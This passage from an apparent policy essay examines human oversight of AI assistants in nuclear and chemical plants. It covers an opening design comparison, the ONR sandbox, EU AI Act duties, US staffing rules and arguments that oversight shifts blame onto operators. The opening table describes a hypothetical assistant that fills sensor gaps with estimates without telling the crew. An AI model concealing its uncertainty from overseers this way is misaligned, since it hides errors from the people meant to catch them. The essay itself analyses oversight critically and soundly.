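| How do people monitor it? | One operator works out the leak rate and location without looking at its answer | The crew judges it by how sensible it sounds |
| How does it monitor itself? | It withdraws its diagnosis when its sensors disagree | It fills the gap with an estimate and does not tell the crew |
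| What shows that people need to step in? | An alarm, or a mismatch with the operator's own result | The crew has to sense that something is wrong |
| How do people take over? | One switch clears its screens, and the supervisor announces the change | Its procedure stays open beside the crew's |
| When can it take over again? | After the event, once an engineer has found the fault and tested the repair | It comes back by itself when the sensors agree |

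Monitoring is likely to be the hardest part. If the operator needs 12 minutes to find the leak independently, waiting for that result removes most of the time the assistant saves. The company can reduce the delay by sorting the crew's actions by what happens if the advice is wrong. Replacing the leaking water is sensible wherever the leak is, so the crew can start at once. Isolating the wrong steam generator would leave the leaking one connected and take a sound one out of use, so that step should wait for confirmation.

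### What the 2026 sandbox concluded

British nuclear law mostly sets goals. A company has to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable, and it can choose the means if it can justify them. The 2026 sandbox found no fundamental reason why the proposed uses of AI would be incompatible with this approach. ONR also took the project as confirmation that goal-setting suits new technology better than detailed rules, which take time to catch up.

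This conclusion is narrow in scope. The participants had limited information, and ONR says that whether either use can meet the requirements depends on its detailed design. Both uses involved AI that interprets images and stops learning before it goes into service, and neither put an AI in control of a running reactor. The project also aimed, in part, to speed up the use of AI.

One of its cases shows how easily a company could overstate human oversight. An AI would examine X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would review every image in which it found an unacceptable defect but only occasionally check those it cleared. The target was to detect 90 per cent of such defects. Suppose 10 welds in 1,000 are defective, the AI misses one, and the radiographer checks 5 per cent of the cleared images. The missed weld has a 5 per cent chance of being checked. If the AI deteriorated and missed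 five, the radiographer would still have only about a 23 per cent chance of seeing any of them. These checks can eventually reveal that the AI is getting worse, but the safety case cannot rely on them to catch a particular bad weld.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and to give them authority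 and support.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses that includes critical infrastructure, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts most systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

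The critical-infrastructure category covers AI intended as a safety component in running digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI safety component in a nuclear power station appears to qualify because the station supplies electricity. Chemical works are not on the list, so if a plant in Rotterdam let an AI like the one at Yokkaichi control a distillation column, this category would not cover it, however dangerous the column. The Act could still apply to an AI that is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, but those duties start only in August 2028.

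Much also depends on what counts as a safety component. Under the amended definition, it is a part whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

There is a good case that the duty of oversight applies to the leak assistant, even if its supplier calls it "user assistance", because a crew that followed its wrong advice could release radioactivity. The company could reply that other protection would contain the mistake. If so, the duty may not apply, and oversight is also less needed. The turbine maintenance software is a harder case because its errors would do harm only indirectly and years later.

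A supplier cannot avoid the duties just by adding a person. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not by itself make the system low-risk. The draft also treats several AI components that together serve a high-risk purpose as one system, which would stop a supplier from avoiding the duties by splitting the leak assistant into harmless-looking parts.

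### American staffing rules and the joint guidance

American nuclear law deals with oversight partly by specifying who must be present. The NRC sets minimum crews for existing power stations. A station with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. Part 53, the newer rules for commercial reactors, allows an applicant to propose its own staffing plan, supported by human factors evidence.

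The version of Part 53 that the NRC proposed in 2024 described a class of reactor that could meet its safety limits without any human action, and allowed operators of those reactors to work under a general licence instead of individual ones. The owner would have to prove that the plant needs no human help in an accident. An applicant that wanted a smaller crew because an AI makes the diagnoses would face a harder task, since it would have to show what that crew could do when the AI was wrong.

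In December 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers chemical works. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to keep people involved in important decisions and to make sure that the plant can carry on safely if the AI fails. They also warn that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether regulators, insurers and customers ask companies to follow it.

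### Does oversight only move the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people can be blamed for the failures of machines they barely control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the companies behind it. Elish's cases include Three Mile Island and Air France 447, where confusing displays contributed to what the public took to be human error.

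In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the driver supervising it was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before. The board blamed the driver's inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver could have watched the road, so the blame was partly fair. But Uber had relied on a person to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, despite having good reason to doubt this from research on complacency.

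In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Green studied government decisions about people, not industrial plants, but a company could use an operator's presence in the same way to justify an AI that it could not otherwise defend.

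The best reply is that a well-written duty makes companies supply what overseers need. The AI Act places its main duties on the supplier and the operating company, not on the individual operator. If an operator had no way to stop the AI, or no authority to do so, that would be evidence that the supplier or the operating company had broken the law. Without such a duty, a company could install the AI with no stop control and still blame the crew.

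This reply works for equipment and authority, which an inspector can check, but less well for attention. Article 14 sets no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. A supplier might try to satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning in the manual, but Skitka's students kept following wrong instructions after being told to verify them.

Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the proposed oversight works. A good nuclear safety case already includes this kind of evidence about human actions, and companies could extend it to AI by testing whether crews catch an assistant's wrong advice. The results would also help to settle who is to blame if something later goes wrong. If crews missed the assistant's error in four trials out of ten and the company installed the assistant anyway, the managers who accepted that result would have more to explain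 than an operator who missed the same error on shift, because the trials had given the company reason to expect it.
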